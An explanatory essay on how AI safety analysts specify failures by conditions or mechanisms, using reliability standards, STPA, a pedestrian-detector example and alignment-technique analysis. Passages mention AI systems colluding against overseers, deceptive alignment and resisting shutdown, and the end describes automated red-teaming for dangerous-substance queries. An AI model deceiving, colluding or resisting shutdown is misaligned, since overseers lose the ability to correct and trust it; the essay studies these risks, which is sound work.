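# Conditional and causal specifications of failure in AI safety analysis

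## How engineers distinguish failures, conditions, causes and mechanisms

In AI safety analysis, a specification of failure is a statement, precise enough for others to test, about when, how often or by what process an AI system goes wrong. Analysts write these statements mostly for learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules their designers wrote. Learned systems include image recognisers in cars, language models and many of the filters that companies place around language models.

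Specifications come in two main styles. A conditional specification gives the conditions under which a failure occurs, or occurs at a given rate, but not how they bring it about. A mechanistic specification also gives the process that connects the conditions to the failure. For example, "The detector misses more pedestrians on unlit roads" is conditional. Adding "because it finds people by their contrast with the background, and darkness removes the contrast" makes it mechanistic.

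Some researchers think a safety analysis only needs to specify the conditions under which a system fails, while others think an analyst who cannot name a mechanism does not know enough to vouch for the system. An intermediate view is that people can establish a causal claim by testing whether a condition makes a difference to failure, without any account of the mechanism. The word "causal" makes the dispute harder to follow because some researchers use it to mean that changing one thing changes the outcome, and others use it to mean that a certain process produces the outcome. Reliability engineers had to draw similar distinctions for valves and relays, and they have separate terms for most of them.

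### The standard vocabulary

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes international standards for electrical and electronic technology, also maintains a dictionary of technical terms, the *International Electrotechnical Vocabulary* (IEV), available online as Electropedia. Part 192 (2015) covers dependability, which is roughly a product's ability to do what people require of it when they require it. A pedestrian detector in a car can illustrate the terms in Part 192. A camera feeds images to a neural network, which is supposed to report every person on or near the road.

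Electropedia defines a failure as a "loss of ability to perform as required". A failure is an event that leaves the item in a state engineers call a fault. The definition presupposes a requirement, so if nobody has specified the distance at which the detector must report a person, there is no fact of the matter about whether it failed at sixty metres. The word "loss" fits learned systems less well. A relay that starts sticking has lost an ability it once had, but a network that misses people in dark coats has probably missed them since its training ended. Electropedia's definition of *systematic fault* (2015), a fault that appears whenever particular conditions of use arise, is closer to this case. Writers on AI still use the word "failure" for such cases, which does little harm as long as the requirement is clear.

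A failure mode is the way an item fails. Electropedia's examples are a valve that does not open, an engine that does not start and, for software, timeout logic that times out too early. The detector's failure modes include missing a person who is there, reporting a person who is not there, and reporting a real person too late for the car to brake. These descriptions leave out the circumstances of the failure and what happened inside the network. Writers on AI sometimes stretch the term to cover circumstances, as when someone calls long conversations "a failure mode" of a chatbot, although in engineering terms a long conversation is a condition.

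Engineers can do much useful analysis with failure modes alone. In failure modes and effects analysis, a standard technique, the analyst lists the ways a product or process might fail and traces the local and overall effects of each. Identifying causes is optional. IEC TC 56, the International Electrotechnical Commission's committee for dependability, writes in its summary of the standard for this technique that the analysis "may also include" the causes of the failure modes.

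Electropedia's *failure cause* (2024) defines the term as a "set of circumstances that leads to failure". The circumstances can originate at any stage from writing the specification to maintenance, so one set can combine circumstances from different stages. For the detector, it might include both the unlit road on the night of the accident and a decision two years earlier to train the network on very few night scenes.

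Electropedia's *failure mechanism* (2015) defines a failure mechanism as a "process that leads to failure" and notes that the process may be physical, chemical, logical or some combination. Corrosion and the slow growth of a crack are both mechanisms. Including logical processes extends the definition to software. The detector's mechanism is whatever sequence of computations turns a dim image of a person into the output "nobody there".

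The IEC has since marked that entry obsolete, but this is weak evidence that the meaning changed. Electropedia's *failure cause* (2015) is also marked obsolete, and the 2024 text differs only in changing "may" to "can" in the note. Electropedia's *failure mode* (2015) is obsolete too, and its revisers reworked the notes but kept the definition. The term *failure mechanism* has much the same sense outside the IEC. IADC Lexicon's *Failure Mechanism*, from a drilling industry glossary, reproduces a 2007 American Petroleum Institute definition that differs from the IEC's mainly in having "other" where the IEC has "logical".

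GlobalSpec's *Failure Analysis of Engineering Materials*, a textbook excerpt about electronic components, describes causes as what makes mechanisms occur, and gives high current density and stress concentrations as examples of causes. The mechanism is the process that ends in a failure, and the mode is the manner of that failure. For example, on a dark road (cause), the network's computation goes wrong (mechanism), and the car receives no report of a person who is there (mode).

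What counts as the mechanism of a failure depends on the level of analysis, so a request for "the mechanism" is incomplete unless it states the level. *Failure Mechanisms*, a maintenance page by the packaging company Tetra Pak that follows the standard ISO 14224, places the mechanism one level further down in the equipment than the failure it explains, so the mechanism of a larger unit's failure is a failure mode of a smaller part. If a pump stops delivering because a seal leaks, "seal leaks" is the mechanism for the pump and the failure mode for the seal. Similarly, for a neural network, "it relies on contrast" is a mechanism to the engineer responsible for the car, but to a researcher who studies the inside of the network, it describes behaviour that still needs explaining.

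### Where the standard puts the line

The IEC defines a "cause" as a set of circumstances, or in other words a set of conditions. Somebody who specifies a failure by its conditions may therefore be stating its cause in the standard's sense. Engineers distinguish circumstances from process, which is different from the contrast between "conditional" and "causal" specifications, although that contrast sounds like one between correlation and explanation.

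However, the IEC defines a cause as circumstances that "lead to" failure and a mechanism as a process that does the same. Leading to a failure means more than occurring alongside it, but the IEC offers no test for distinguishing the two.

Two official definitions of systematic failure show a similar tension. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2015), from the dependability vocabulary, defines it as a "failure that consistently occurs under particular conditions of handling, storage or use". An engineer can reproduce such a failure by deliberately applying the same conditions, although, according to the entry, not every reproducible failure is systematic. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), from the functional-safety standard IEC 61508, defines it as a failure that has a deterministic link to a certain cause and that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or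 something similar can remove.

Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, pointed out that these definitions conflict because separate committees, with almost no members in common, wrote them. A tester can show that a failure is systematic in the dependability sense just by setting up the conditions and watching for the failure. The functional-safety sense also requires the tester to identify a cause and argue that only redesign will eliminate it.

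IEC 61508 classifies every failure of a safety-related system as either random or systematic. Random hardware failures result from degradation, and all other failures are systematic. Ladkin says of "random" in this sense, which differs from the statistical one, "It means that your kit breaks." Sources disagree about how to classify human error. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* counts an operator's slip from tiredness or stress as random, while the notes to IEC 61508 list human error in operating the hardware among the causes of systematic failure. Failures of a neural network are easier to classify. Its weights, the numbers set by training, do not corrode or wear out, so every failure that comes from them is systematic under IEC 61508, although the chips that run the network can break.

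IEC 61508 says in its notes that engineers can predict the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but not the rate of systematic ones, because the events that lead to them are hard to foresee. Under that classification, anyone who uses a learned system's conditions of failure to put a number on its risk is attempting a prediction that the standard says cannot be made accurately.

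Schäbe (2025) explains in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* that a systematic failure occurs as soon as an outside influence activates an error built into the system. The influence arrives at random, so the failure does too, and it is deterministic only in the sense that it has one well-defined, identifiable cause. The paper is about hardware, but one of its examples is a software error, and the same reasoning applies to a detector that cannot detect people in the dark. It will miss them at unpredictable times, whenever someone is on a dark road. How often that occurs depends on the exposure, written P(C), which is the share of use in which the condition is met.

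Schäbe also describes a mixed case in which designers make a part too thin and it breaks from fatigue after some years. Fatigue is an ordinary random mechanism, but a design error allowed it to occur. Someone classifying the failure by its mechanism would therefore call it random, while someone classifying it by its cause would call it systematic.

### Three grades of claim

Suppose the operator of a fleet of cars finds in the logs that the detector misses a larger share of pedestrians when the headlights are on. This is an association between F, "the detector misses a pedestrian who is there", and C, "the headlights are on". The probability of F given C, written P(F | C), is the share of cases with the headlights on in which the detector missed someone. The operator has found that P(F | C) is higher than the same probability with the headlights off. This finding can be sound, and the operator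 could act on it by making the cars drive more slowly whenever the headlights are on.

Switching the headlights off would be a mistake. They are on because it is dark, and the misses are associated with darkness. A claim that changing a condition would change whether or how often failure occurs is a difference-making claim, and it needs a different notation. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced P(F | do(C)), "the probability of F if someone sets C". Here, it is the share of cases that would be misses if someone turned the headlights on every time, overriding whatever normally determines whether they are on.

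The gap between the two quantities is easiest to see side by side. Let d stand for the level of light on the road, and suppose that light is the only thing that influences both the drivers' use of headlights and the detector's misses. Then

P(F | C) = Σ P(F | C, d) · P(d | C)

P(F | do(C)) = Σ P(F | C, d) · P(d)

where the sum runs over all levels of light. Each line is an average of the detector's miss rate, with headlights on, across the levels of light. In P(F | C) each level counts in proportion to how common it is when headlights are on, so night dominates. In P(F | do(C)) each level counts in proportion to how common it is overall, because a person who turns on the headlights at noon does not make the sun go down.

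If headlights had no effect on the network, P(F | do(C)) would be the same with headlights on or off, and darkness would explain the entire association in the logs. But real headlights light up pedestrians, so turning them off at night would cause more misses, even though headlights are associated with more misses in the logs. A condition can therefore be associated with more failures even when the difference it makes is to reduce them.

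If the city installs street lamps and the misses become rarer, then P(F | do(road lit)) is lower than P(F | do(road unlit)), and darkness makes a difference. Someone could test this by switching the lamps on and off on alternate nights along the same stretch of road and counting the misses. Comparing days with nights would give weaker evidence, because people also wear different clothes and walk in different places after dark. The lamp experiment requires no knowledge of the network or inspection of its internals.

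The mechanistic claim adds that the network relies on the contrast between a person's outline and the background, which darkness removes. The lamp experiment is compatible with this claim but cannot establish it, because other processes would have produced the same result. For instance, a camera may keep its shutter open longer in poor light, which blurs moving people, and lamps would prevent that blur too. To tell contrast from blur, the experimenter has to vary one while holding the other constant, for example by having a person in a dark green coat stand still in front of a dark hedge at midday. If the detector misses that person but finds the same person in a white coat, contrast is the better explanation. Both experiments change something and observe the outcome, but the hedge experiment changes a step between the darkness and the miss.

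In the IEC's sense, darkness is a failure cause because it leads to the misses, while headlights are not, because they only accompany the misses. The IEC's phrase "circumstances that lead to failure" reads most naturally as a difference-making claim, and "process that leads to failure" as a mechanistic one, so an author who asks for a "causal" account of failure could be asking for either. A purely conditional specification commits its author only to the association, even if the author believes that the condition makes a difference.

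### What is different about learned systems

Failures of a neural network are usually easier to reproduce than mechanical failures such as a broken valve. Given the same weights, input and random seed (the number that determines any random choices in the computation), the network produces the same output, provided that the hardware and software also do the arithmetic in the same order. Under these conditions, an engineer who saves the camera image in which the detector missed someone can run it again and get the same miss every time.

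Replaying the image shows that the detector always fails on "this exact image", but the car will never meet that image again. The IEC's warning that not all reproducible failures are systematic is relevant here. The condition "images that the detector gets wrong" covers every failure but is just as useless, because nobody can tell that an image belongs to the class until the detector has got it wrong. To be useful for safety, a failure condition has to recur, and people have to be able to recognise it without first observing the harm. "Unlit road, pedestrian in dark clothing" meets both requirements, but somebody has to come up with it, because replaying a single image does not supply it.

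In conventional software, a reviewer can compare the timeout logic a programmer wrote with the specified waiting time and find the line that is wrong. The designers of a learned system also document the network's structure, the choice of training data, the training objective and the code, but all of these can be free of error and the trained network can still miss people in the dark. No design document lists the inputs on which the network will fail, or the reasons. The weights contain the whole process, and anyone with access can read them, but they are a very long list of numbers that no person chose. Retraining may fix the failure on dark roads and create another one somewhere else, again with no record of which inputs the network now handles correctly or incorrectly as a result.

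For a learned system, people have to discover both the conditions of failure and the mechanism after the system exists. The conditions are usually easier to find, because a tester needs only inputs, outputs and a way to tell when an output is wrong.

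## The case for specifying failure by conditions alone

Testers usually find the conditions under which a learned system fails before anyone discovers how it fails, so some analysts define failures by their conditions alone. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, do this for alignment techniques, which are methods for keeping AI systems from causing harm. They call a condition a "failure mode" of a technique if, under that condition, the chance that the technique will not keep people safe is "non-negligible". Engineers use "failure mode" for the way something fails, but Dung and Mai define a failure condition and leave open how the failure happens.

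Dung and Mai examine seven techniques, the most familiar of which is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model towards highly rated ones. Dung and Mai consider seven failure conditions, chosen because each could affect several techniques at once. Some of the conditions concern the AI systems, which may improve in sudden jumps, collude with one another against their overseers, or pretend from early in training to share their developers' goals. Another condition is that judging an answer is not much easier than producing it. Developers may also be unwilling or unable to bear the "safety tax", the added burden of making a system safe.

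Dung and Mai list the safety tax as a way for a technique to fail, which is unusual. Their example is a proposal to build only AI systems no more capable than those of 2010, which would prevent catastrophes if everyone followed it, but many developers would not. Even a technique with a mathematical guarantee of safety can have a failure condition in their sense, because developers may not use it if the resulting systems perform badly. An analyst who looked only for computational mechanisms would miss these cases, because no network computes anything wrongly in them.

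Dung and Mai use the definition in their analysis without arguing that mechanisms are unnecessary. Safety engineers who also write specifications in this form have said more about why they do so.

### Conditions in system safety

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for working out how a system could cause losses such as deaths, damage or a failed mission. It defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when combined with worst-case conditions in the environment. For example, if a chemical plant releases toxic material while the wind is blowing away from people, the release is still a hazard, because in other weather the material would reach them. This definition directs engineers to the release, which they can control, rather than the wind.

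Leveson and Thomas want analysts to state hazards "regardless of the cause". "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight" is a hazard, whereas "brake failure" and "operator is distracted" are possible causes of hazards and belong in a later step.

A hazard in this sense often comes after something has failed. A car getting too close to a pedestrian is a hazard, and the detector's miss may have led to it. A closer equivalent to Dung and Mai's conditions is what Leveson and Thomas call the context of an unsafe control action. A control action is a command from a controller, which can be a person or a computer. Their main example is an aircraft's automatic braking system. Braking is necessary on landing but dangerous on takeoff, so the analyst writes that the system "provides Brake command during a normal takeoff", where "during a normal takeoff" is the context.

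Leveson and Thomas also give two incorrect versions of this sentence. In one, the system brakes "resulting in a collision", which replaces the context with an outcome. In the other, the system brakes when it "incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing", which replaces the context with a cause. They accept only the actual state of the aircraft as context, which keeps mechanisms out of the specification at this step.

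The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 has a similar concept, the triggering condition. This is a specific condition of a driving scenario that sets off a reaction in the system and so contributes to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The standard covers dangers that arise even when a vehicle's electronics are free of faults, and ISO (2022) notes that such dangers are relevant to systems that use machine learning.

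However, neither method ends with the condition. In the last step of STPA, analysts construct loss scenarios that explain why an unsafe control action might occur. For example, an aircraft's braking system might send no command on landing because the wheel speed signal briefly drops to zero during anti-skid operation and the controller registers the aircraft as stopped. Leveson and Thomas write that faulty feedback to a controller "cannot be prevented without understanding the reasons for it". Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) applied STPA to a driverless car in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*. They stress that STPA contributes little to identifying hazards, which analysts have to supply at the start, and they see its contribution as finding the causes.

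ISO likewise pairs each triggering condition with a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness in the system's specification or technical capability that the condition activates. In the braking example, ISO suggests "low accuracy of perception or misclassification by algorithm" as the weakness. This explains little about the cause, since it mostly restates that the system got the sign wrong. An engineer can therefore name a functional insufficiency without knowing much about what happens inside the network.

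These methods support stating the condition first and separately from its causes. The claim that an analysis can stop at the condition goes beyond what they support.

### Reasons to stop at the condition

One condition can cover many mechanisms. Leveson and Thomas discuss a landing in which the automatic brakes do not come on because the controller never receives the signal that the aircraft has touched down. The wheels may be sliding on a wet runway, a filter may be delaying the speed signal, a crosswind may have produced conflicting readings, or a sensor or switch may have broken. They leave the list open, ending it with "Etc." An engineer who specifies the failure as "no brake command during the landing roll" covers all of these causes and any that nobody thought of. Similarly, "unlit road" covers misses caused by low contrast or motion blur.

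Graubohm and colleagues point out that one triggering condition can bring about many different hazardous events, and that one scenario can have many possible triggering conditions. Listing conditions therefore often takes less work than listing every route from condition to harm. But a failure rate measured under a broad condition is an average over all the mechanisms at work in the test, and a repair may remove only one of them.

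People can also avoid or monitor a condition before they understand why the system fails under it. Leveson and Thomas turn each unsafe control action into a requirement by inverting it, so the braking system must not brake during a normal takeoff, whatever the cause. For road vehicles, engineers specify an operational design domain, the conditions under which a driving system is designed to function. ISO lists restricting the function as one remedy for a weakness. An operator who learns that the detector misses people on unlit roads can keep the cars off those roads the same day.

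It matters here whether the operator chooses when to use the system or changes the condition itself. Let F be a miss and C an unlit road. The overall miss rate is

P(F) = P(F | C) · P(C) + P(F | not C) · (1 − P(C))

Suppose 10% of encounters with pedestrians happen on unlit roads, where the detector misses 2% of people, and it misses 0.1% elsewhere. The overall miss rate is then 0.29%. If the operator keeps the cars off unlit roads, P(C) becomes zero and the rate falls to 0.1%. The operator could have read that figure from the logs beforehand, without knowing whether darkness causes the misses.

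The same reasoning works even for headlights, which only accompany the misses. An operator who ran the cars only when drivers normally have their headlights off would see fewer misses, because that is mostly in daylight. Restricting use can succeed with only an association to go on, but changing the condition, for instance by switching the headlights off at night, requires a difference-making claim. The restriction must not disturb the association, though. If drivers began switching their headlights off at dusk to comply, "headlights off" would no longer indicate daylight, and the logged rate would no longer apply.

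Dung and Mai similarly recommend keeping alternative alignment techniques in reserve. If developers recognised that AI systems trained with current methods were resisting shutdown, they could switch to a training method that makes resistance less likely. They could notice the resistance without explaining it, but choosing the replacement depends on a difference-making claim about training methods.

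Specifying the wrong mechanism can also mislead engineers. Suppose they decide the detector misses people in the dark because of low contrast. They add software that brightens dark parts of the image, test it on people standing still, and find that the detector no longer misses them. If the real problem is blur from the camera's longer exposure, the detector will still miss people who are walking. Engineers who had specified only "unlit road", and tested with pedestrians moving as they usually do, would have noticed these failures.

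Leveson and Thomas keep component-level causes out of their hazards for a related reason. They warn that mentioning such causes too early restricts the analysis and makes less obvious causes easy to overlook. Graubohm and colleagues similarly criticize the worked example of STPA in ISO 21448, in which the analyst lists causal factors without first writing out full loss scenarios. They think this could considerably reduce the number of triggering conditions found, because analysts would consider only weaknesses they already know about. But both groups still want analysts to identify causes, and their warnings are about when and how to do so. A badly chosen condition, such as "headlights on", can also mislead analysts.

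Finally, outsiders can test a conditional claim without access to the system's internals. A tester must be able to produce the condition, run the system and recognise a failure. ISO's examples of suitable tests include injecting potential triggering conditions, simulation and driving on a test track. A city can run some of these tests on a supplier's pedestrian detector without seeing the network's weights.

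Analysts also need little causal information to write down the conditions. With *FSTPA-I*, a formal framework for the first main step of STPA, the engineer supplies only the variables that describe the system's state, the timing of the control actions and the safety constraints. The framework is intended as a basis for others to automate the analysis.

The argument from testing is weaker for Dung and Mai's conditions. A tester can darken a road, but nobody can make AI capabilities jump suddenly and then count how often RLHF fails. Dung and Mai acknowledge that whether techniques would fail in new circumstances is inherently uncertain.

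### Objections

An obvious complaint about Dung and Mai's definition is that "non-negligible" is vague, since they give no threshold. If the threshold is low enough, every circumstance is a failure condition, because no technique is perfectly reliable anywhere.

This vagueness causes trouble in Dung and Mai's own analysis of iterated amplification. In this technique, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AI systems, and developers then train a stronger system on the combined result. Dung and Mai write that the systems working on the parts "may be prone" to deception and collusion, but their summary table marks the technique as free of both problems. This may be a slip, but without a threshold, a reader cannot tell whether "may be prone" means a non-negligible chance.

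The best reply is that analysts can set a threshold without specifying mechanisms. ISO has them choose an acceptance criterion, such as one accident per so many kilometres, based on traffic statistics. They then set a validation target, such as a number of hours driven without hazardous behaviour, as evidence that the system meets the criterion. ISO defines unreasonable risk in terms of society's moral concepts, and knowing the mechanism would not settle which risks are unreasonable. Knowing that a network relies on contrast also doesn't tell analysts how often someone gets hurt.

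This reply works well for cars, because people can measure accidents per kilometre. It helps less with a condition such as early deception by an AI system, where analysts have no similar rate to compare with a threshold. Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain", and replacing "non-negligible" with a more precise word would not change that.

A more serious objection is that two of Dung and Mai's seven conditions are nearly circular. One is that somebody produces, by accident or on purpose, "the conditions for emergent misalignment". Emergent misalignment is the finding that further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make a language model misbehave in many unrelated areas. The other condition is that systems generalise from alignment training "in dangerous ways". To say that systems generalise dangerously is close to saying that the safety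 technique has failed.

Leveson and Thomas would reject both wordings. They warn analysts against using "unsafe" in the description of a hazard, as in "Aircraft experiences unsafe flight", because the hazard is meant to specify what "unsafe" means. They report that some analysts who wrote hazards this way struggled with the rest of the analysis and missed important cases. ISO comes close to the same mistake in its braking example, where it describes the triggering condition as the circumstance that leads the system to misidentify the sign. A test engineer could not use that description until someone replaced it with a specific condition, such as "low sun behind a rectangular sign".

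Dung and Mai mainly want to compare techniques, and a nearly circular condition can still serve that purpose. They conclude that six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposal to build systems that explain and predict but do not pursue goals, so it does not depend on alignment training. These findings are informative even if nobody can say in advance when a system will generalise dangerously. Broad wording also covers undiscovered triggers of emergent misalignment, whereas "someone trains the model on insecure code" covers only a known one. But a developer who wants to avoid or watch for the condition needs the narrower wording.

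The objection most relevant to the debate about mechanisms is that Dung and Mai state their claims as conditions but defend them with causal explanations. They conclude that collusion is not a failure condition for RLHF because people give the feedback directly, so there is no second AI system to collude with. Collusion can defeat a variant in which another AI system gives the feedback, because the two systems might cooperate. RLHF fails when judging answers is no easier than producing them, because people cannot reward true statements if they cannot tell which ones are true.

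These stories are causal in different senses. The claim about collusion is mostly a difference-making claim, that replacing the human raters with an AI system introduces a new risk. It relies on the training setup, which developers know, and not on what happens inside the trained network. Dung and Mai's argument about representation engineering is closer to a mechanistic claim. This technique locates and alters patterns of internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai expect it to guard against emergent misalignment because researchers have found that this misbehaviour correlates strongly with internal representations of "persona features".

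A defender of conditional specifications can answer that the reasons for believing a claim are not part of the claim. A theory about contrast might lead an engineer to suspect that the detector misses more people on unlit roads. If a test confirms this, the finding stands even if the theory is wrong. Some of Dung and Mai's verdicts also rest on observation. Dung and Mai count emergent misalignment as a failure condition for RLHF because experimenters observed it in models trained with RLHF, and that observation would stand whatever its explanation.

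Most of the verdicts, though, are untested. As far as Dung and Mai know, no state-of-the-art system has been produced by iterated amplification, and no one has demonstrated debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, in a highly capable general system. If the causal reasoning behind one of these verdicts is wrong, there is no measured rate to support it. Conditions can be enough when someone has tested them, but an untested condition is only as credible as the causal reasoning behind it, so the analyst still has to defend a mechanism even if the wording leaves it out.

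Graubohm and colleagues seem to have reached a similar view in practice. They added a step to STPA in which analysts record explicit triggering conditions, along with the functional insufficiencies that justify the causal link between each condition and the loss scenario.

### What makes a condition useful

The arguments for specifying failure by conditions alone succeed only if people can identify the conditions before the harm occurs, as they can identify unlit roads with a map or a light sensor.

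Deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pretends to share human goals until people can no longer stop it, is a harder case. Dung and Mai describe this condition without circularity, because a system could be pretending whether or not it gets the chance to do harm. But overseers who see only its behaviour would see a well-behaved system while it was pretending. Identifying the condition in time might require examining the system's internals, which would remove one of the main attractions of a conditional specification.

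The description of the condition must also leave out the harm. Otherwise the claim that failure occurs under the condition is true by definition, and no test could refute it. ISO's useful convention is to call something a "potential triggering condition" until someone has established that it can set off the relevant reaction. For example, an engineer first describes low sun behind a sign in ordinary terms and then finds out whether it makes the car brake.

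Finally, someone must be able to estimate the exposure, P(C). A condition contributes P(F | C) · P(C) to the overall failure rate, so a condition with a high chance of failure may matter little if it is rare. A detector that fails half the time under a condition that holds in one encounter in a million adds 0.5 failures per million encounters, while one that fails once in a thousand times under a condition that holds in half of all encounters adds 500. Dung and Mai's definition includes only P(F | C). For automated vehicles, ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), a standard classification of operating conditions, can help engineers estimate exposure, because they can count how often a fleet meets a condition that everyone describes in the same way.

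Exposure is harder to estimate when people deliberately look for the condition. ISO 21448 does not cover cybersecurity threats or deliberate abuse, but Leveson and Thomas address them by having analysts concerned with security ask how an adversary could bring about each cause. For a language model, people who want harmful answers will repeat any kind of request that works, so the share of such requests in last month's logs may be a poor predictor of next month's share.

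Among Dung and Mai's conditions, "judging an answer is not much easier than producing it" comes closest to meeting all the requirements, while "systems generalise dangerously" meets none of them. Researchers can test the first by giving people a sample of tasks and comparing how well they judge answers with how well they produce them. It does not mention harm, and developers can estimate how much of a model's work consists of such tasks.

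Even a list of well-chosen conditions can be incomplete. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) summarises how ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. A list of failure conditions covers only the known hazardous scenarios. When Graubohm and colleagues analysed how a driverless car might get too close to a pedestrian, they listed two dangerous behaviours, failing to stop for someone in the lane and leaving the lane towards someone nearby. They warned that any behaviour an analyst forgets at this stage will be missing from all the later steps. Wan's (2025) master's thesis, *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, states that engineers still have no mature method for identifying triggering conditions systematically. A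 list of conditions may therefore be short because the system rarely fails or because the search was brief.

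## Finding failure conditions in learned systems and estimating their risk

Engineers can anticipate only some failure conditions and have to search for the rest. Most search methods treat the learned system as a black box, meaning the tester chooses inputs, runs the system and checks the outputs without looking at the weights. Such a search usually produces many individual failures, and someone still has to work out what condition they share and how often it will arise in use.

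### Searching a simulator

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes between finding any single failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

To falsify the pedestrian detector, an engineer needs a simulator, a list of things the simulator can vary (the person's path, the height of the sun, noise in the camera) and a requirement, such as "the car never comes within one metre of a pedestrian". If the system works well, nearly all random runs will end safely. Falsification algorithms therefore score each run, for example by the smallest distance between car and pedestrian. A run where the car came within 1.2 metres is more promising than one where it stayed five metres away, so the algorithm tries variations on it. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic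 Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) describes this as an optimisation problem over the inputs and lists genetic algorithms and deep reinforcement learning among the methods researchers have used to solve it.

A falsification algorithm will happily return a pedestrian who sprints straight at the car, which no detector could do much about. Adaptive stress testing (AST) reduces this problem by searching for the most likely failure. At each moment of the simulated drive, the algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a stumble by the pedestrian or a burst of camera noise. The simulator then moves forward one step and reports whether a failure has occurred. The algorithm loses points for every improbable disturbance and loses many more if the run ends without a failure. Over many runs it learns to cause failures with the least improbable disturbances it can find. If disturbances at different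 steps are independent, the target is the failing sequence x₁, …, x_T with the largest value of

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T)

where p is a probability model that the engineer supplies. Suppose a stumble has a probability of 1 in 100 and a badly corrupted image 1 in 1,000. If the car hits the pedestrian after two stumbles or after one corrupted image, AST should settle on the corrupted image, because two stumbles have a joint probability of only 1 in 10,000.

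According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), adaptive stress testing (AST) can find failures without simplifying the scenario, even when many other road users are moving. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) presented a version that covers a range of starting conditions in one search and treats the simulator as a black box, so engineers can use it without access to the simulator's code.

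The output is still a single scenario. To find a failure condition, the engineer can rerun the scenario with one thing changed. If the detector misses a pedestrian when the sun is low but finds the same pedestrian when the sun is high, the sun's height made a difference in the simulator. Simulation supports such claims better than driving logs do because testers can set conditions that they would have to wait for on a road. However, a simulator that does not reproduce lens glare will never reveal a failure caused by it, and "most likely" only means most likely under the assumed probability model.

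### Finding groups of inputs with high error

Companies often have large sets of recorded inputs with correct answers, and they can search these for groups on which the system does badly. Researchers call such groups slices. If people have labelled each image with attributes such as the time of day and the weather, the search can be as simple as computing the error rate for each label and each combination of labels.

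Searching many combinations of labels can turn up false failure conditions. With twenty yes-or-no labels, there are 760 ways to pick two labels and a value for each. If the error rate were the same everywhere and an analyst tested all 760 groups at the usual 5% significance level, about 38 of them would look bad by chance. An analyst should therefore check any group found this way on data that wasn't used to find it.

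Labels also limit the search to properties that somebody thought of recording. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) instead grouped inputs by similarity, using a separate model that represents images and text in the same mathematical space. This also let their method propose a description of each group in words. In 1,235 test cases where they knew the underperforming group in advance, the method identified it in only 36%, though this was 12 percentage points better than earlier methods.

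In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) looked for new triggering conditions, meaning driving conditions that set off hazardous behaviour, and relied on people to name them. Their system was a car with four lidars, which measure distance with laser pulses, and a neural network that drew boxes around the objects the lidars picked up. They studied misses, meaning objects in the ground truth with no matching detection. Most of the recordings came from European highways. They report a dataset of about 20,000 instances, but their breakdown by driving context lists 199,645 highway points and 863 urban ones.

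Two experts started by drawing a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it influences. They drew arrows to "miss" from occlusion (something blocks the view of the object), truncation (part of the object is out of view) and reflection. In the diagram, weather influences reflection through the state of the road and the light. The diagram came from an earlier paper. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2023) also mapped where around the car the misses occurred and found that the system performed better close to the car.

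A computer then filled in the probabilities by counting. For each combination of conditions u, the estimated probability of outcome x is

θ(x | u) = (number of training cases with both x and u) / (number of training cases with u)

Adee and colleagues trained the network on a random 80% of the data. For each object in the other 20%, they looked up the probability that the network gave to the actual outcome. They turned this into a p-value, roughly the share of training cases with an outcome at least as improbable. If more than 5% of the objects in a scene had p-values below 5%, they flagged the scene as poorly explained by the diagram. They flagged about 3.7% of the test scenes, few enough for people to look at one by one.

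For misses, the experts looked at 62 flagged scenes. In 29 they saw no candidate for a new condition and attributed the result to chance. In the other 33 they saw at least one. The most common candidates were traffic density and vehicle dimensions (20 scenes each), followed by the division into lanes (13) and whether a vehicle was parked, stopped or moving (11). Five scenes contained cars loaded on a trailer.

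To test a candidate, Adee and colleagues added it to the diagram, recalculated the probabilities and counted the flagged scenes again. If the new condition matters, fewer scenes should look surprising. Adding traffic density as an influence on misses reduced the number of flagged scenes by about 25%, and adding it as an influence on occlusion reduced the number by about 50%, so the experts accepted both. Adding vehicle activity increased the number by 29%, and they rejected it. Adding the distinction between highway and urban driving reduced the number by only 4%, which they called inconclusive because there was so little urban data.

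Traffic density is a useful finding because an operator can measure it before anything goes wrong. But the test shows only that a diagram containing traffic density fits the recordings better. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that a missing third variable may explain the apparent effect on misses. The experts also identified traffic density from scenes in the same recordings that were used to confirm it, so new recordings would provide a stronger test. The method also flags anything improbable under the diagram, not only detector failures. In eight scenes, the experts instead blamed errors in the supposedly correct answers.

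### Searching for prompts that make a language model fail

The input to a language model is text, so another language model can write the test cases. This is called automated red-teaming, after the "red team" that plays the attacker in a military exercise. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a simple form of it in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They prompted a version of the language model Claude, trained without the usual refusals, to write queries designed to extract instructions for making a dangerous substance. They sampled 100,000 of these queries and measured how likely each was to succeed against other Claude models.

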